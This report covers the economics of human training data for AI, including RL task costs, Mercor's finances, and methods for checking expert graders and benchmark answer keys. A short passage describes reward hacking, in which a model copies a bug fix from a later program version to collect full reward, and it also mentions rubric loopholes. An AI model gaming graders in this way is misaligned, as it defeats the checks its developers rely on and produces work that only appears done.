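To measure how well people do a task, as a baseline for models, experts have to do the whole task rather than judge the result. At $100 an hour, one professional's attempt at an average GDPval task would cost about $670, compared with about $180 for the first review of it. Several attempts per task give a better baseline than one because people's performance varies, but each additional attempt costs as much as the first.

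### How much is a training task worth?

A company that pays $200 for a task may spend ten times as much on computing to train a model with it. Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that this makes cheap reinforcement learning (RL) tasks a false economy. All three work at Mechanize, a start-up that builds training environments, so they have an interest in AI companies paying more for such environments, but their reasoning is easy to check.

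They start with the length of an attempt. Models read and write text in tokens, which are pieces of words, and the record of one attempt at an advanced task in August 2025 was about 100,000 tokens long. Epoch AI had found that such records were growing fivefold each year, so Erdil and colleagues expected about 500,000 within a year. They assumed that a model makes 64 attempts at each task, as DeepSeek's R1 did in training. For the price they used $15 per million tokens, which is what xAI was charging customers for text from its Grok 4 model. One training run would then cost:

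$$\frac{500{,}000 \times 64 \times \$15}{1{,}000{,}000} = \$480 \text{ per task}$$

Companies reuse tasks in experiments and later models. If a task is used five times, the computing for it costs $2,400 in total. At the 100,000 tokens typical when the analysis was written, five uses would cost $480, so the analysis argued that spending much less than $500 on a task was inefficient even then.

Erdil and colleagues treat data and computing as complements: each is worth more when there is enough of the other. They compare spending $2,400 on training on a $100 task to putting cheap tyres on a Ferrari. They predicted that AI companies would soon spend a few thousand dollars per task for their flagship models, and rely more on full-time experts and less on large numbers of low-paid contractors.

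Some cheap tasks do waste computing. People in the industry told Barber and Denain that many simulated websites are too buggy to be useful. A flawed grader can be worse than a useless one, because it may teach the model to cheat. For example, if a task asks a model to fix a bug in an old version of a program, but the model can find the later versions, it can copy the fix and collect the full reward. Builders usually have to revise a task many times to remove such shortcuts.

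A numerical example shows when the expensive task is the better buy. Suppose that half of the tasks sold for $200 are sound, compared with nine in ten of those sold for $1,500. The company can't tell which are which, so it trains on all of them, and only the sound ones help:

$$\text{cost per sound task} = \frac{\text{price} + \text{computing}}{\text{share sound}}$$

If each task uses $2,400 of computing, a sound task costs $5,200 when the tasks are the cheap kind and about $4,330 when they are the expensive kind, so the extra care saves money. If each task uses only $240 of computing, the figures are $880 and about $1,930, and the cheap tasks are the better buy. The two kinds cost the same when computing comes to about $1,425 per task. The prices and shares are invented, but they show that the argument for expensive tasks depends on a large computing bill.

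The estimate may not hold for a typical task. One critic thought it overstated what companies would soon spend on the average environment by a factor of ten or more. Much training uses smaller tasks, and models don't reason at great length about most of them. The token prices customers pay also include a mark-up, which could easily be threefold. The critic put the cost of a long attempt at 10 cents to $1, whereas Erdil and colleagues' figures imply $7.50. With 64 attempts in each of five uses, the critic's range comes to $32 to $320 per task.

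Erdil and colleagues have a reason for using the customer price. If xAI could have sold the same computing to customers at $15 per million tokens, it gave up that amount by using the chips for training. But this holds only if customers were waiting to buy it. A company with spare capacity at night gives up much less.

Token prices also change quickly, so a figure from August 2025 is a poor guide to a training run at the end of 2026. Erol and colleagues list OpenAI's o1 model, released in December 2024, at $60 per million tokens of output. Eight weeks later OpenAI released o3-mini at $4.40, which did about as well on difficult science and mathematics questions. Attempts have probably also become longer. If the fivefold yearly growth continued, an advanced task would take about 800,000 tokens by December 2026 and 2.5 million by the following August. The table shows the computing cost per task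 for several combinations, all with 64 attempts and five uses.

| Length of one attempt | At $15 per million tokens | At $5 | At $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 tokens | $480 | $160 | $32 |
| 500,000 tokens | $2,400 | $800 | $160 |
| 800,000 tokens | $3,840 | $1,280 | $256 |
| 2,500,000 tokens | $12,000 | $4,000 | $800 |

The $5 column shows roughly what the computing would cost if customers still paid $15 and two-thirds of that were mark-up. A long software task in late 2026 would then still use well over $1,000 of computing, and the argument for buying good tasks would be fairly strong, though it would be weak for a short question about a spreadsheet. The critic accepted that companies would pay this much for some high-quality environments and disagreed mainly about the typical one.

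A company should keep paying for a better task as long as each extra dollar prevents more than a dollar of waste. That limit could be $300 or $3,000, and it need not be close to what the company spends on computing, even where computing is expensive.

A company can also test tasks with a model before committing to them. If the model fails all 64 attempts at a task, the task may be impossible, and the company can ask another expert to try it without seeing the answer. In the example, the model's attempts cost a fifth of the full computing bill, or less with a smaller model. This test is much worse at finding tasks that reward cheating, because their scores look like those of ordinary tasks that the model sometimes solves.

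In January 2026, five months after the prediction, people in the industry gave Barber and Denain prices of $200 to $2,000. Only the top of that range reaches the lower end of the predicted "a few thousand dollars". Prices may have risen since, particularly for long tasks, and the prediction was about flagship models rather than the whole market.

Companies also appear to spend far less on tasks than on computing, judging by total budgets. The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on training environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with a projected $19 billion for OpenAI's research computing in 2026. The ratio of about one to nineteen is only a rough indication, because the companies differ in size and research computing covers much more than training on these tasks.

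One reason for the gap may be that money is easier to spend on computing. A company can order another $1 billion of chips from suppliers that already make them in huge numbers. To spend the same amount on tasks at $2,000 each, it would need 500,000 of them. Task builders told Barber and Denain that they already struggled to maintain quality as they grew.

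## Where does the money go between the AI company and the expert?

In the earlier example, experts earned $300,000 for grading 1,000 comparisons. An AI company that ordered the comparisons from a data vendor would pay more than that, because the vendor also has to find the experts, run the project and cover its own costs. The vendor's gross revenue is everything it bills its customers. Its payout is the part it passes on to contractors. Its gross margin is the share of revenue left after direct costs, which are chiefly the payout:

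$$\text{gross margin} = \frac{\text{gross revenue} - \text{direct costs}}{\text{gross revenue}}$$

Mercor's gross margin was 33 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. If experts' pay is the only direct cost, a vendor with that margin would bill:

$$\frac{\$300{,}000}{1 - 0.33} \approx \$448{,}000$$

The vendor keeps about $148,000, and each comparison costs the buyer $448 instead of $300. The vendor's share is 33 per cent of the bill but equals a 49 per cent mark-up on the experts' pay, so it sounds smaller when given as a margin. The table applies Mercor's past and forecast margins to the same job.

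| Mercor's gross margin | Bill for $300,000 of expert work | Vendor keeps | Experts get, per dollar billed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% (2025) | $411,000 | $111,000 | 73 cents |
| 33% (second quarter of 2026) | $448,000 | $148,000 | 67 cents |
| 46% (forecast for 2027) | $556,000 | $256,000 | 54 cents |
| 56% (forecast for 2030) | $682,000 | $382,000 | 44 cents |

*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information, gives all four margins. It isn't fully reliable, because it wrongly presents a comparison with the whole of 2025 as growth over the same period a year earlier. But *揭秘Mercor* (周一笑, 2026) also gives 33 per cent for the second quarter, which fits a payout of about two thirds. The 27 per cent margin for 2025 is less certain, because it implies that contractors got up to 73 per cent of revenue, slightly more than the 60 to 70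 per cent in *A 23-year-old’s AI startup wants a $20bn valuation* (The Next Web, 2026).

The split has changed little since Mercor began. Its first client, in 2023, paid $500 a week for an engineer, who received about 70 per cent of it.

### What the vendor's third pays for

The expert who writes an item shares the 67 cents with its reviewers, who are also contractors. The earlier rubric took ten hours to write and two to review, so the writer gets about 56 cents of the buyer's dollar and the reviewer about 11.

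The vendor pays for recruitment and vetting out of the remaining 33 cents, and the cost per hour of work falls the longer the expert stays. 周一笑 describes a Mercor advertisement for experts in Chinese law who would work at least 20 hours a week for about two months at $70 to $80 an hour. Applicants went through two AI interviews and a paid trial. At 20 hours a week and $75 an hour, an expert who completed the project would earn about $13,000, and a vendor with a 33 per cent margin would keep about $6,400. If the client cancelled after a week, the vendor would keep about $740, which might not cover the trial.

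Project managers brief the experts, answer their questions and move them between tasks. Checking hours also takes staff time. On some hourly projects, software regularly captures contractors' screens, and Mercor's policy requires a person to review these screenshots before deducting any hours. A vendor also needs security staff and lawyers, particularly after a data theft like Mercor's in March. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, says Forbes has reported manipulated bonus payments at Mercor and suspected North Korean infiltration of its contractor network.

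Inference, the running of AI models, may cost Mercor more than any of this. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, which announced Mercor's latest funding round, Foody (2026) wrote that the company spends three times as much on inference as on employees' salaries. Contractors receive two thirds of each dollar of revenue and the gross margin is the rest, so most of the inference bill must come out of the margin.

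The table gives a rough breakdown based on that ratio. Sacra puts Mercor's staff at more than 400 and estimates that its gross revenue was running at $3 billion a year by the end of October 2026. The staff count may be out of date, so the table also shows the result for 1,000 employees. The average salary of $200,000 is a guess.

| Where a dollar paid to Mercor might go | With 400 employees | With 1,000 employees |
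|---|---|---|
| Contractors, including reviewers | 67 cents | 67 cents |
| Employees' salaries | 3 cents | 7 cents |
| Running AI models | 8 cents | 20 cents |
| Everything else, including profit | 22 cents | 6 cents |

"Everything else" includes offices, payment fees, insurance, security, lawyers and tax as well as profit, so even the 22 cents could leave only a modest profit. Sacra puts Mercor's profit for the first half of 2025 at $6 million. That is about 7 cents per dollar of revenue if a quarter of the year's revenue came in that half, and less if more of it did. Mercor was reportedly taking in more cash than it spent as of early 2026.

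Mercor assumes in its forecasts that its margin will keep rising. It could raise the margin by paying contractors less or by selling the same product more than once. Deeptune, which it bought in July, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. Copying one of these for another customer costs very little, whereas each new rubric requires additional hours from an expert.

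### Two billion dollars, or a third of it

In July 2026, The Information reported from Mercor's financial documents that the company had $614 million in gross revenue in the first half of the year, 70 per cent more than in all of 2025. That implies gross revenue of about $361 million in 2025. That month, Foody said revenue was running at more than $2 billion a year.

Both figures can be right. As The Information explains, a start-up's "annualized revenue" is typically the past month's revenue multiplied by 12. Two billion dollars a year is about $167 million a month. The average for the first half was $102 million a month, so June must have been well above average. The method works reasonably well for a company that sells subscriptions, since most of its customers will still be there next month. It is riskier for a data vendor, whose customers buy in batches and can stop when a batch is finished.

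Mercor's revenue figures can be partly checked against its payments to contractors, which it said in May were more than $14 million a week. If contractors received two thirds of the $614 million, they were paid almost $16 million a week over 26 weeks, which fits. But at the same share, annual revenue of $2 billion would mean paying them nearly $26 million a week. Either orders jumped shortly before the July announcement, or Mercor was already paying well over $14 million a week in May.

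After paying contractors, Mercor keeps between $600 million and $800 million of its $2 billion in annualised gross revenue as of June, according to The Next Web. In November, investors valued it at $20 billion, which is ten times that revenue and about 30 times what it keeps if its margin is 33 per cent. On Sacra's revenue estimate for October, the valuation is about seven times gross revenue and 20 times what Mercor keeps.

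Reporting the whole bill as revenue can be legitimate. A building firm counts the money it pays bricklayers as revenue because it is responsible to the customer for the house. But comparing gross revenue with a software company's revenue is misleading, because the software company may keep most of each dollar. Comparisons between vendors also have to use the same measure. The Information reported in 2026 that Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training had reached nearly $1 billion, up from $550 million in January. That figure is also gross, so it can be compared with Mercor's $2 billion but not with the $600 million to $800 million.

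Publicly listed vendors publish audited accounts, which are more reliable than leaked documents. Innodata, an American vendor, reported about $170 million in revenue for 2024 and a gross margin of roughly 40 per cent, somewhat above Mercor's. The two margins aren't strictly comparable, because Innodata employs much of its workforce in Asia instead of hiring contractors by the project. Appen, an Australian vendor, disclosed that its work for Google brought in $82.8 million in 2023 at a gross margin of 26 per cent, close to Mercor's reported margin two years later.

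### A few per cent of an AI company's budget

Anthropic's stock-market filing shows revenue of $16.286 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). The company's operating costs were therefore about $17 billion, of which computing and infrastructure made up 53 per cent.

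At most $559 million of the rest went to Mercor. According to Mercor's accounts, that is how much it received in the same six months from all makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. It was about 91 per cent of Mercor's gross revenue and would equal 3.3 per cent of Anthropic's operating costs. Anthropic paid only part of it, because Mercor's customers also included OpenAI, Google DeepMind and newer companies such as Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, but Anthropic presumably bought from other vendors too.

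The $1 billion or more that Anthropic discussed spending on training environments in the year from September 2025 gives a similar answer. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) puts the company's 2025 revenue at nearly $4.6 billion, and Almazora's *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (2026) puts its operating loss at more than $8 billion. Adding the two gives its costs for 2025, of which $1 billion is about 8 per cent. At the rate of early 2026, it is only 3 per cent of a year's costs. The $1 billion was planned spending, and it included simulated workspaces as well as experts' time but excluded other kinds of human data, such as preference comparisons.

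The comparison for OpenAI is less exact, because Hovde's estimate dates from 2025 and isn't limited to expert work. That estimate, roughly $1 billion a year for each leading company, would be about 5 per cent of OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026.

Human data's share of an AI company's spending depends heavily on how total spending is measured. Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of this came from revaluing financial instruments as the company became more valuable. Adding the net loss to revenue would therefore overstate Anthropic's spending, at $97 billion, and make human data's share look close to zero. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company's cash flow in that half was positive, at $3.9 billion.

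Reports also differ on how much computing Anthropic has promised to buy. The figure was $518 billion in the September headlines and roughly $800 billion in Mowshowitz's account a month later. Anthropic may have signed more contracts in between, or the totals may cover different commitments. These aren't yearly costs, so they aren't comparable to one year's spending on experts.

### What the free text would have cost

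These percentages count only the human work that AI companies pay for. Before post-training, a model learns from trillions of words that people wrote for other purposes, mostly without payment from the company. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimate what it would cost to hire people to write that text. They studied 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024 and found that the text would usually cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as training the model on it. The ratio was about 300 for GPT-4 and about 6,000 for DeepSeek-V3.

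The calculation needs only a typing speed and a wage. Kandpal and Raffel assume 30 words a minute and $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries:

$$\frac{\$3.85}{30 \times 60} \approx \$0.0021 \text{ per word}$$

A trillion words would cost about $2.1 billion. The training costs compared with this figure include hardware, energy and, for some models, research staff salaries.

Kandpal and Raffel deliberately used a very low price per word, which allows no time for thinking, research or corrections. At this rate, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would have cost $85,560 to write, but its fifteenth edition cost $32 million before printing. The $1,600 paid for a single rubric in the earlier example would buy about 750,000 words, the length of ten novels.

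The number of words, on the other hand, is probably too high. Kandpal and Raffel set out to price an equally useful collection of text, but they price one of equal size. Text from the web contains copies, boilerplate and pages that add almost nothing to a model, and no company would pay to have these written again. They also cite research in which training on the same text four times did little harm, so a company that had to pay by the word might buy about a quarter as much. That would lower GPT-4's ratio from 300 to 75. The dataset would have to be 300 times smaller for the text to cost the same as the training, so the main result still holds for GPT-4, and a realistic price per word would strengthen it. The result is less certain for models with ratios close to 10.

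Comparing the text's value with everything a company spends on computing, not just one training run, would test the paper's title more fairly. Kandpal and Raffel value the training text for each of several recent models at more than $10 billion. Anthropic now spends $10 billion on computing in about seven months. Much of this computing serves customers, but a company could also use the same text to train several models. The text may well be worth more than any one training run costs without being an AI company's largest cost over several years.

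Even a correct replacement cost is only the most that a sensible buyer would pay, since at a higher price the buyer would commission new text instead. It doesn't establish what the writers are owed. Kandpal and Raffel also consider the argument that a model learns from text as people do. If an engineer reads a blog post about the programming language Rust and earns a promotion by applying it, nobody thinks the engineer owes the blogger a share of the raise. Another objection is that compulsory payment would leave only the richest companies able to train models. The paper's figures support this. The text would cost more than a tenth of annual revenue for eight of the ten companies examined, and more than all of it for three. Kandpal and Raffel suggest royalties as one alternative to paying in advance.

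Experts get paid to evaluate AI answers because companies can't collect these evaluations from the web as they do published writing. A physician's blog post may already be online when a company looks for training data, but someone has to ask her what she thinks of a new model's answer.

### Living on a handful of customers

If human data makes up 3 to 8 per cent of an AI company's costs, a 10 per cent increase in vendors' prices adds less than 1 per cent to its total bill. The company would usually rather pay that than delay a training run for lack of data, so vendors as a group have some power over prices. 周一笑 goes further and says that companies like Mercor are starting to gain control over OpenAI and Anthropic.

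An individual vendor has much less power, because experts can register with its competitors too. Hornstein, in *Venture's AI Fever Goes Nuclear*, warns of the risk to Mercor if one of the big AI companies switches to a rival. A large customer can use the threat of switching to ask for a discount. If the buyer of the 1,000 comparisons got 10 per cent off the $448,000 bill and the experts' pay stayed the same, the amount the vendor keeps would fall by 30 per cent, from $148,000 to $103,000. This gives the vendor a strong reason to recover some of the discount by paying contractors less.

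So far, Mercor's margin has risen even though almost all its revenue comes from AI companies. Evidently, either these customers haven't forced prices down much or Mercor has cut its costs faster than prices fell. But orders were growing very quickly at the time. Annualised revenue doubled in the four months to July even though Meta had stopped buying. A vendor would find it harder to replace a customer that large in a shrinking market.

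Suppose that for every $100 a vendor bills, it keeps $33 after paying its experts and spends $27 on salaries, software and other overheads, which leaves a profit of $6. If a customer that provides 30 per cent of revenue leaves, the vendor bills $70 and keeps $23.10, but its overheads stay at $27 until it dismisses staff or reduces its use of AI models. It now loses $3.90. The loss would be far larger if the vendor also had to keep paying the experts, but they are contractors, so their pay stops when the work does.

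Appen lost a customer of about this size in early 2024, when Google ended its contract. Google had provided roughly 30 per cent of Appen's $273 million in revenue in 2023. Innodata also depends heavily on one customer, which provided around half its revenue in 2024.

Customers can also bypass a vendor, and Mercor grew by letting them do so. It once recruited more than a thousand engineers for AI companies through Scale AI. After some of these engineers complained about payments and management, Mercor began selling to AI companies directly. Mercor now recruits and manages experts, but lets customers keep control of the data and work with the experts directly. A customer that learns to recruit and manage experts itself won't need Mercor.

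Mercor raised $750 million in November, which gives it some protection against a bad year, but part of the money went to employees who sold shares. Nvidia, an important customer, was one of the investors.

In the longer term, Mercor plans to find other kinds of customers. In its fundraising documents, it lists Citi, Blue Owl and the payments company Ramp among its clients and forecasts gross revenue of nearly $69 billion in 2030. It expects less than a third of that to come from makers of foundation models and 57 per cent from the Fortune 2000, a list of large companies.

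Even on this forecast, AI companies might have to spend much more. If they provided just under a third of the revenue in 2030, they would pay Mercor almost $23 billion a year, about 13 times the rate in June 2026. The Fortune 2000 would pay $39 billion, an average of almost $20 million per company. In June, Mercor's customers other than foundation model makers were together paying at an annual rate of about $180 million.

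## How is the experts' work checked?

A careless preference comparison looks much like a careful one, because both consist of a choice between two responses and a few lines of explanation. To be sure of the choice, a buyer would have to pay another expert to redo the work. Vendors and AI companies therefore rely on a mix of cheaper checks, starting before the expert is hired.

### Entry tests and gold tasks

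Mercor allows applicants three retakes of its AI interview, according to Contrary Research. The retakes help good applicants who had a bad day, but they also help weak ones. If attempts are independent, an applicant with a 30 per cent chance of passing each time has a 76 per cent chance of passing at least once in four attempts.

A test on the actual work is harder to bluff through. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how the company hired developers to find unfair problems in an older coding benchmark. Its engineers first carefully labelled 50 problems themselves and used them to test applicants. The 93 developers who took part were experienced in Python but didn't necessarily know the software projects the problems came from, so OpenAI gave them time to study those projects.

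A vendor can keep testing people after they start by using gold tasks, which are items with known answers placed among the ordinary work. These work much better for catching people who aren't doing the work than people who do it slightly badly. Suppose a grader has to get 14 of 20 gold tasks right, and each task has two possible verdicts. Someone who guesses has about a 6 per cent chance of passing, someone who is right 70 per cent of the time has a 61 per cent chance, and someone who is right 80 per cent of the time has a 91 per cent chance.

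Gold tasks are also expensive when each one takes a long time. If a task takes an hour and pays $100, 20 gold tasks cost $2,000 per grader. An expert who works four hours a week, roughly the average estimated earlier for Mercor, would need five weeks to finish them.

Gold tasks need a right answer, which questions of taste often lack. A vendor can use the majority view of respected experts instead, but then the test measures whether a grader agrees with those experts. And if a gold answer is wrong, the test penalizes graders who answer correctly.

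### What a second and third opinion buys

Asking several people to grade the same item needs no answer key. If each grader is right 80 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

The same calculation for five graders gives 94.2 per cent. The last column of the table shows the result when graders' errors are not all independent. In this case, one item in ten misleads every grader, and errors on the rest are independent. Each grader is still right 80 per cent of the time overall.

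| Graders per item | Cost of 1,000 items at $100 a grading | Right, independent errors | Right, with a shared misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | $300,000 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | $500,000 | 94.2% | 89.0% |

If the graders' errors are independent, adding a second and third grader costs a little over $2,000 per additional correct verdict, much as in the earlier example, but adding a fourth and fifth costs about $4,300. With the shared misconception, adding graders never raises accuracy above 90 per cent. Experts may share misconceptions because they learned from the same textbook, received the same unclear instructions or asked the same chatbot.

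The buyer can get the same result as a majority vote of three graders for less by asking two first and a third only if they disagree. If each grader is right 80 per cent of the time, two independent graders disagree on 32 per cent of items, so this takes an average of 2.32 gradings per item instead of three.

A majority vote isn't always the right rule. OpenAI had three developers look at each of 1,699 coding problems and discarded a problem if any one of them reported a serious flaw. If each developer independently notices a flaw 60 per cent of the time, a majority vote catches 65 per cent of the flawed problems, while OpenAI's stricter rule catches 94 per cent. The stricter rule also discards more sound problems. If each developer wrongly objects to one sound problem in ten, it discards 27 per cent of them. OpenAI discarded 68.3 per cent of the problems and acknowledged that this was probably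 overzealous.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Majority voting gives every expert the same weight. Suppose that Ana is right 90 per cent of the time, Ben and Carl are each right 60 per cent of the time, and they make their errors independently. The majority is then right only 79 per cent of the time, so the buyer would do better to use Ana's answers alone, but must first find out that she is the most accurate.

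In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for doing this, with the example of anaesthetists judging whether patients were fit for an operation. It uses the pattern of agreement. If two graders choose between two equally common verdicts, make independent errors and are right with probabilities $p_i$ and $p_j$, they agree this often:

$$a_{ij} = p_i p_j + (1-p_i)(1-p_j)$$

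Ana therefore agrees with Ben 58 per cent of the time and with Carl 58 per cent of the time, while Ben and Carl agree 52 per cent of the time. Someone who knows only these three percentages can work backwards. Writing $c_{ij} = 2a_{ij} - 1$ for the agreement beyond chance:

$$2p_{\text{Ana}} - 1 = \sqrt{\frac{c_{AB}\, c_{AC}}{c_{BC}}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16 \times 0.16}{0.04}} = 0.8 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad p_{\text{Ana}} = 0.9$$

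The full Dawid–Skene method handles any number of graders and verdicts, and allows for graders who make one kind of mistake more than another, such as passing bad work more often than they fail good work. It begins with a provisional answer to each item, usually the majority vote, and then repeats two steps:

1. Compare each grader's verdicts with the provisional answers to estimate $\theta^{(j)}_{kl}$, the probability that grader $j$ gives verdict $l$ when the true answer is $k$. Also estimate $\pi_k$, the share of items whose true answer is $k$.
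2. Use these estimates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer to each item, where $y_{ij}$ is the verdict that grader $j$ gave on item $i$:

$$P(z_i = k \mid \text{verdicts}) \;\propto\; \pi_k \prod_j \theta^{(j)}_{k,\,y_{ij}}$$

The steps continue until the numbers stop changing. If Ana passes an answer and Ben and Carl both fail it, her verdict multiplies the odds of a pass by 0.9/0.1, or 9, and Ben's and Carl's each divide the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. The odds come to 4 to 1 for a pass, so the answer passes despite the majority.

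The method still assumes that errors are independent, given the true answer. Suppose Ben and Carl learned the same mistaken rule and now agree 90 per cent of the time, though each is still right only 60 per cent of the time. The formula above then rates Ana, the real expert, at 59 per cent accuracy and the other two at 95 per cent. A few gold tasks would expose the mistake. The method also needs many items graded by the same people, which is hard to arrange when experts work a few hours a week on tasks that take an hour each.

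### Senior review and adjudication

Review by a senior expert can catch errors that the graders share, unless the senior expert shares them too. Vendors often can't afford to have every item reviewed, so how they choose the sample matters. In the Chinese order described earlier, where subcontractors took care over only the first 5 per cent of the items, a buyer who picked three items at random from the whole order would have had a 1 in 8,000 chance of seeing only careful work.

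Reviewers can also defer too readily to a verdict they are shown. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the company's check of a newer coding benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in which engineers formed their own view of each task before reading an automated analysis.

Adjudication means settling a dispute between graders, usually by asking someone else. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Sentiment Analysis in Pregnancy-Related Weight Discussions*, two experts labelled the sentiment of 210 Reddit posts and agreed on 124. After adjudication, 200 posts had a majority label, which matched one expert's original label 76.5 per cent of the time and the other's 82.5 per cent. Both figures include the 124 posts on which the experts had agreed from the start. If adjudication didn't change those labels, the majority label matched the first expert's on only 29 of the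 other 76 posts and the second's on 41.

Sometimes there is no majority rating to adopt. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, three experts rated how well each of 85 exam questions matched what students were supposed to learn. All three agreed on one question, two agreed on another 35, and all three gave different ratings to the other 49. They agreed much better on whether a question was negatively worded (a kappa of 0.751). Rewriting the rating scale would probably have helped more than having a fourth expert settle the 49 disputes, because the result would mostly have been that person's opinion.

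### Trial runs against models

Before using a rubric, a company can test it by scoring answers whose quality is already known. If a poor answer scores as well as a good one, the criteria are missing something. Experts can also read the answers a model writes when it is trained against the rubric, since those are likely to reveal any loopholes.

A trial run can also expose a wrong answer key. If several models repeatedly give the same answer and it differs from the official one, someone should check the official answer. The models' agreement doesn't prove that the official answer is wrong, because they can all make the same mistake.

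### Experts who hand in AI-written work

A contractor who needs ten hours to write a rubric could have a chatbot write it in minutes. The buyer would then be paying expert rates for text it could have generated itself, with the same blind spots it hired the expert to correct.

Vendors can run submissions through an AI detector, but the results are hard to act on. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are AI-written, and a detector catches 80 per cent of them and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. It flags 80 AI-written items and 45 human-written ones, so more than a third of its flags are wrong. Rubrics are especially hard to check this way because their short true-or-false statements leave little room for personal style. Software that records the contractor's screen gives better evidence, though it won't show a chatbot open on a phone. A reviewer can also call the contractor and ask them to explain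 a few of their choices.

Chatbot use is even harder to detect in preference comparisons, because a contractor can let a chatbot choose and submit only the choice. Contractors who use the same chatbot will agree unusually often, so both majority voting and the Dawid–Skene method will rate them as reliable. Gold tasks help only when the chatbot gets the answer wrong.

Huxiu mentions reports of Chinese data companies having experts put their names to synthetic (model-generated) data. It gives no figures, so the reports show only that insiders talk about the practice. A vendor that does this has no reason to run a detector, so the buyer has to find the problem itself.

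### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam used several of these checks, and a large share of its answers still turned out to be doubtful. For the exam, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the vendor Scale AI wanted questions at the edge of human knowledge that the best models couldn't answer. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes an open call with a $500,000 prize fund, which paid $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

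Contributors first had to try their questions on several leading models, and only those the models failed to answer correctly went on to human reviewers. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. Experts with graduate degrees reviewed these and suggested improvements, and a second round of review determined which to accept. But reviewers didn't have to check the full reasoning behind an answer if doing so would take more than five minutes, and few people can verify a research-level chemistry answer in that time.

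Testing the questions against models made the problem worse. When the official answer to a question is wrong, a model that answers correctly gets marked wrong, so the question passes as a hard one. Suppose that only 5 per cent of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong official answer, and that the models never made the same mistake. All 3,500 would have got through, making up 27 per cent of the 13,000. The real number is unknown, and many attempts were probably revisions of earlier ones, but a small error rate can grow several-fold in this way. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, also traces the errors to the way the organisers selected questions.

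After the release, Scale AI announced a reward for the first person to report each major error. The organisers also had students at American universities work through some of the questions in full.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit that builds AI tools for scientists, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It used its own AI agent to search the scientific literature and had independent experts check the results. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, about 29 per cent of the answers were wrong or misleading. Ríos reports that published research supported around half of the answers and that around a fifth depended on how one read the question.

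Phan and colleagues arrived at lower figures. They put expert disagreement with the official answers at 15.4 per cent for the whole exam and about 18 per cent for biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25 per cent if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed, so the counting rule explains much of the gap between 18 and 29 per cent. The two sides also used different kinds of evidence, expert reviews and published papers. A reviewer can disagree with an answer that no paper contradicts, and papers can be wrong.

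Alibaba, the company behind the Qwen models, then checked all 2,500 questions. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined outside experts' views, eight attempts at each question by several models, and a final decision by Alibaba's reviewers. It accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 unresolved.

It would be wrong to conclude that only 27 per cent of the exam was sound. Some revisions corrected only the explanation, which doesn't affect a model's score. The published scores allow a better estimate. GPT-5.2 gained 38.04 percentage points on questions without images where the question or answer had changed, and 9.95 points on all questions without images. If its score on the unchanged questions stayed the same, the share that changed was:

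$$\frac{9.95}{38.04} \approx 26\%$$

Estimates based on the other models' scores range from 24 to 29 per cent. Some of these changes only fixed notation, so the share with a wrong answer is probably lower.

| Estimate by | Questions | Share | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | About 29% | Answer is wrong or misleading according to the literature |
| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | About 18% | Experts disagree with the answer |
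| Phan and colleagues | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% | At least one expert disagrees |
| Phan and colleagues | Whole exam | 15.4% | Experts disagree with the answer |
| Calculated from Zhai and colleagues' scores | All subjects, text only | About 26% | Question or answer needed a change |

After the revisions, every model listed did better on the changed questions than on the exam as a whole. This could be because many of those questions had never been hard and the models had been right all along, because using models as checkers had pulled the new answers towards the models' own, or both.

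Some of the revisions are open to dispute. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each piece. The problem was to say how much of the draft would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was slightly less than all of it, because chips round numbers differently in the two steps. Zhai and colleagues changed this to all of it, which is right in theory, but an engineer who ran the test on real chips might well agree with the original author.

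Even the lowest of these estimates is large for an exam that people use to compare models whose scores may be only a few points apart.

### SWE-bench Verified

Three developers checked each of the 500 coding problems in SWE-bench Verified, and one objection was enough to exclude a problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported a second review of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any flaw they reported. The review found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the 138, or about 82 problems.

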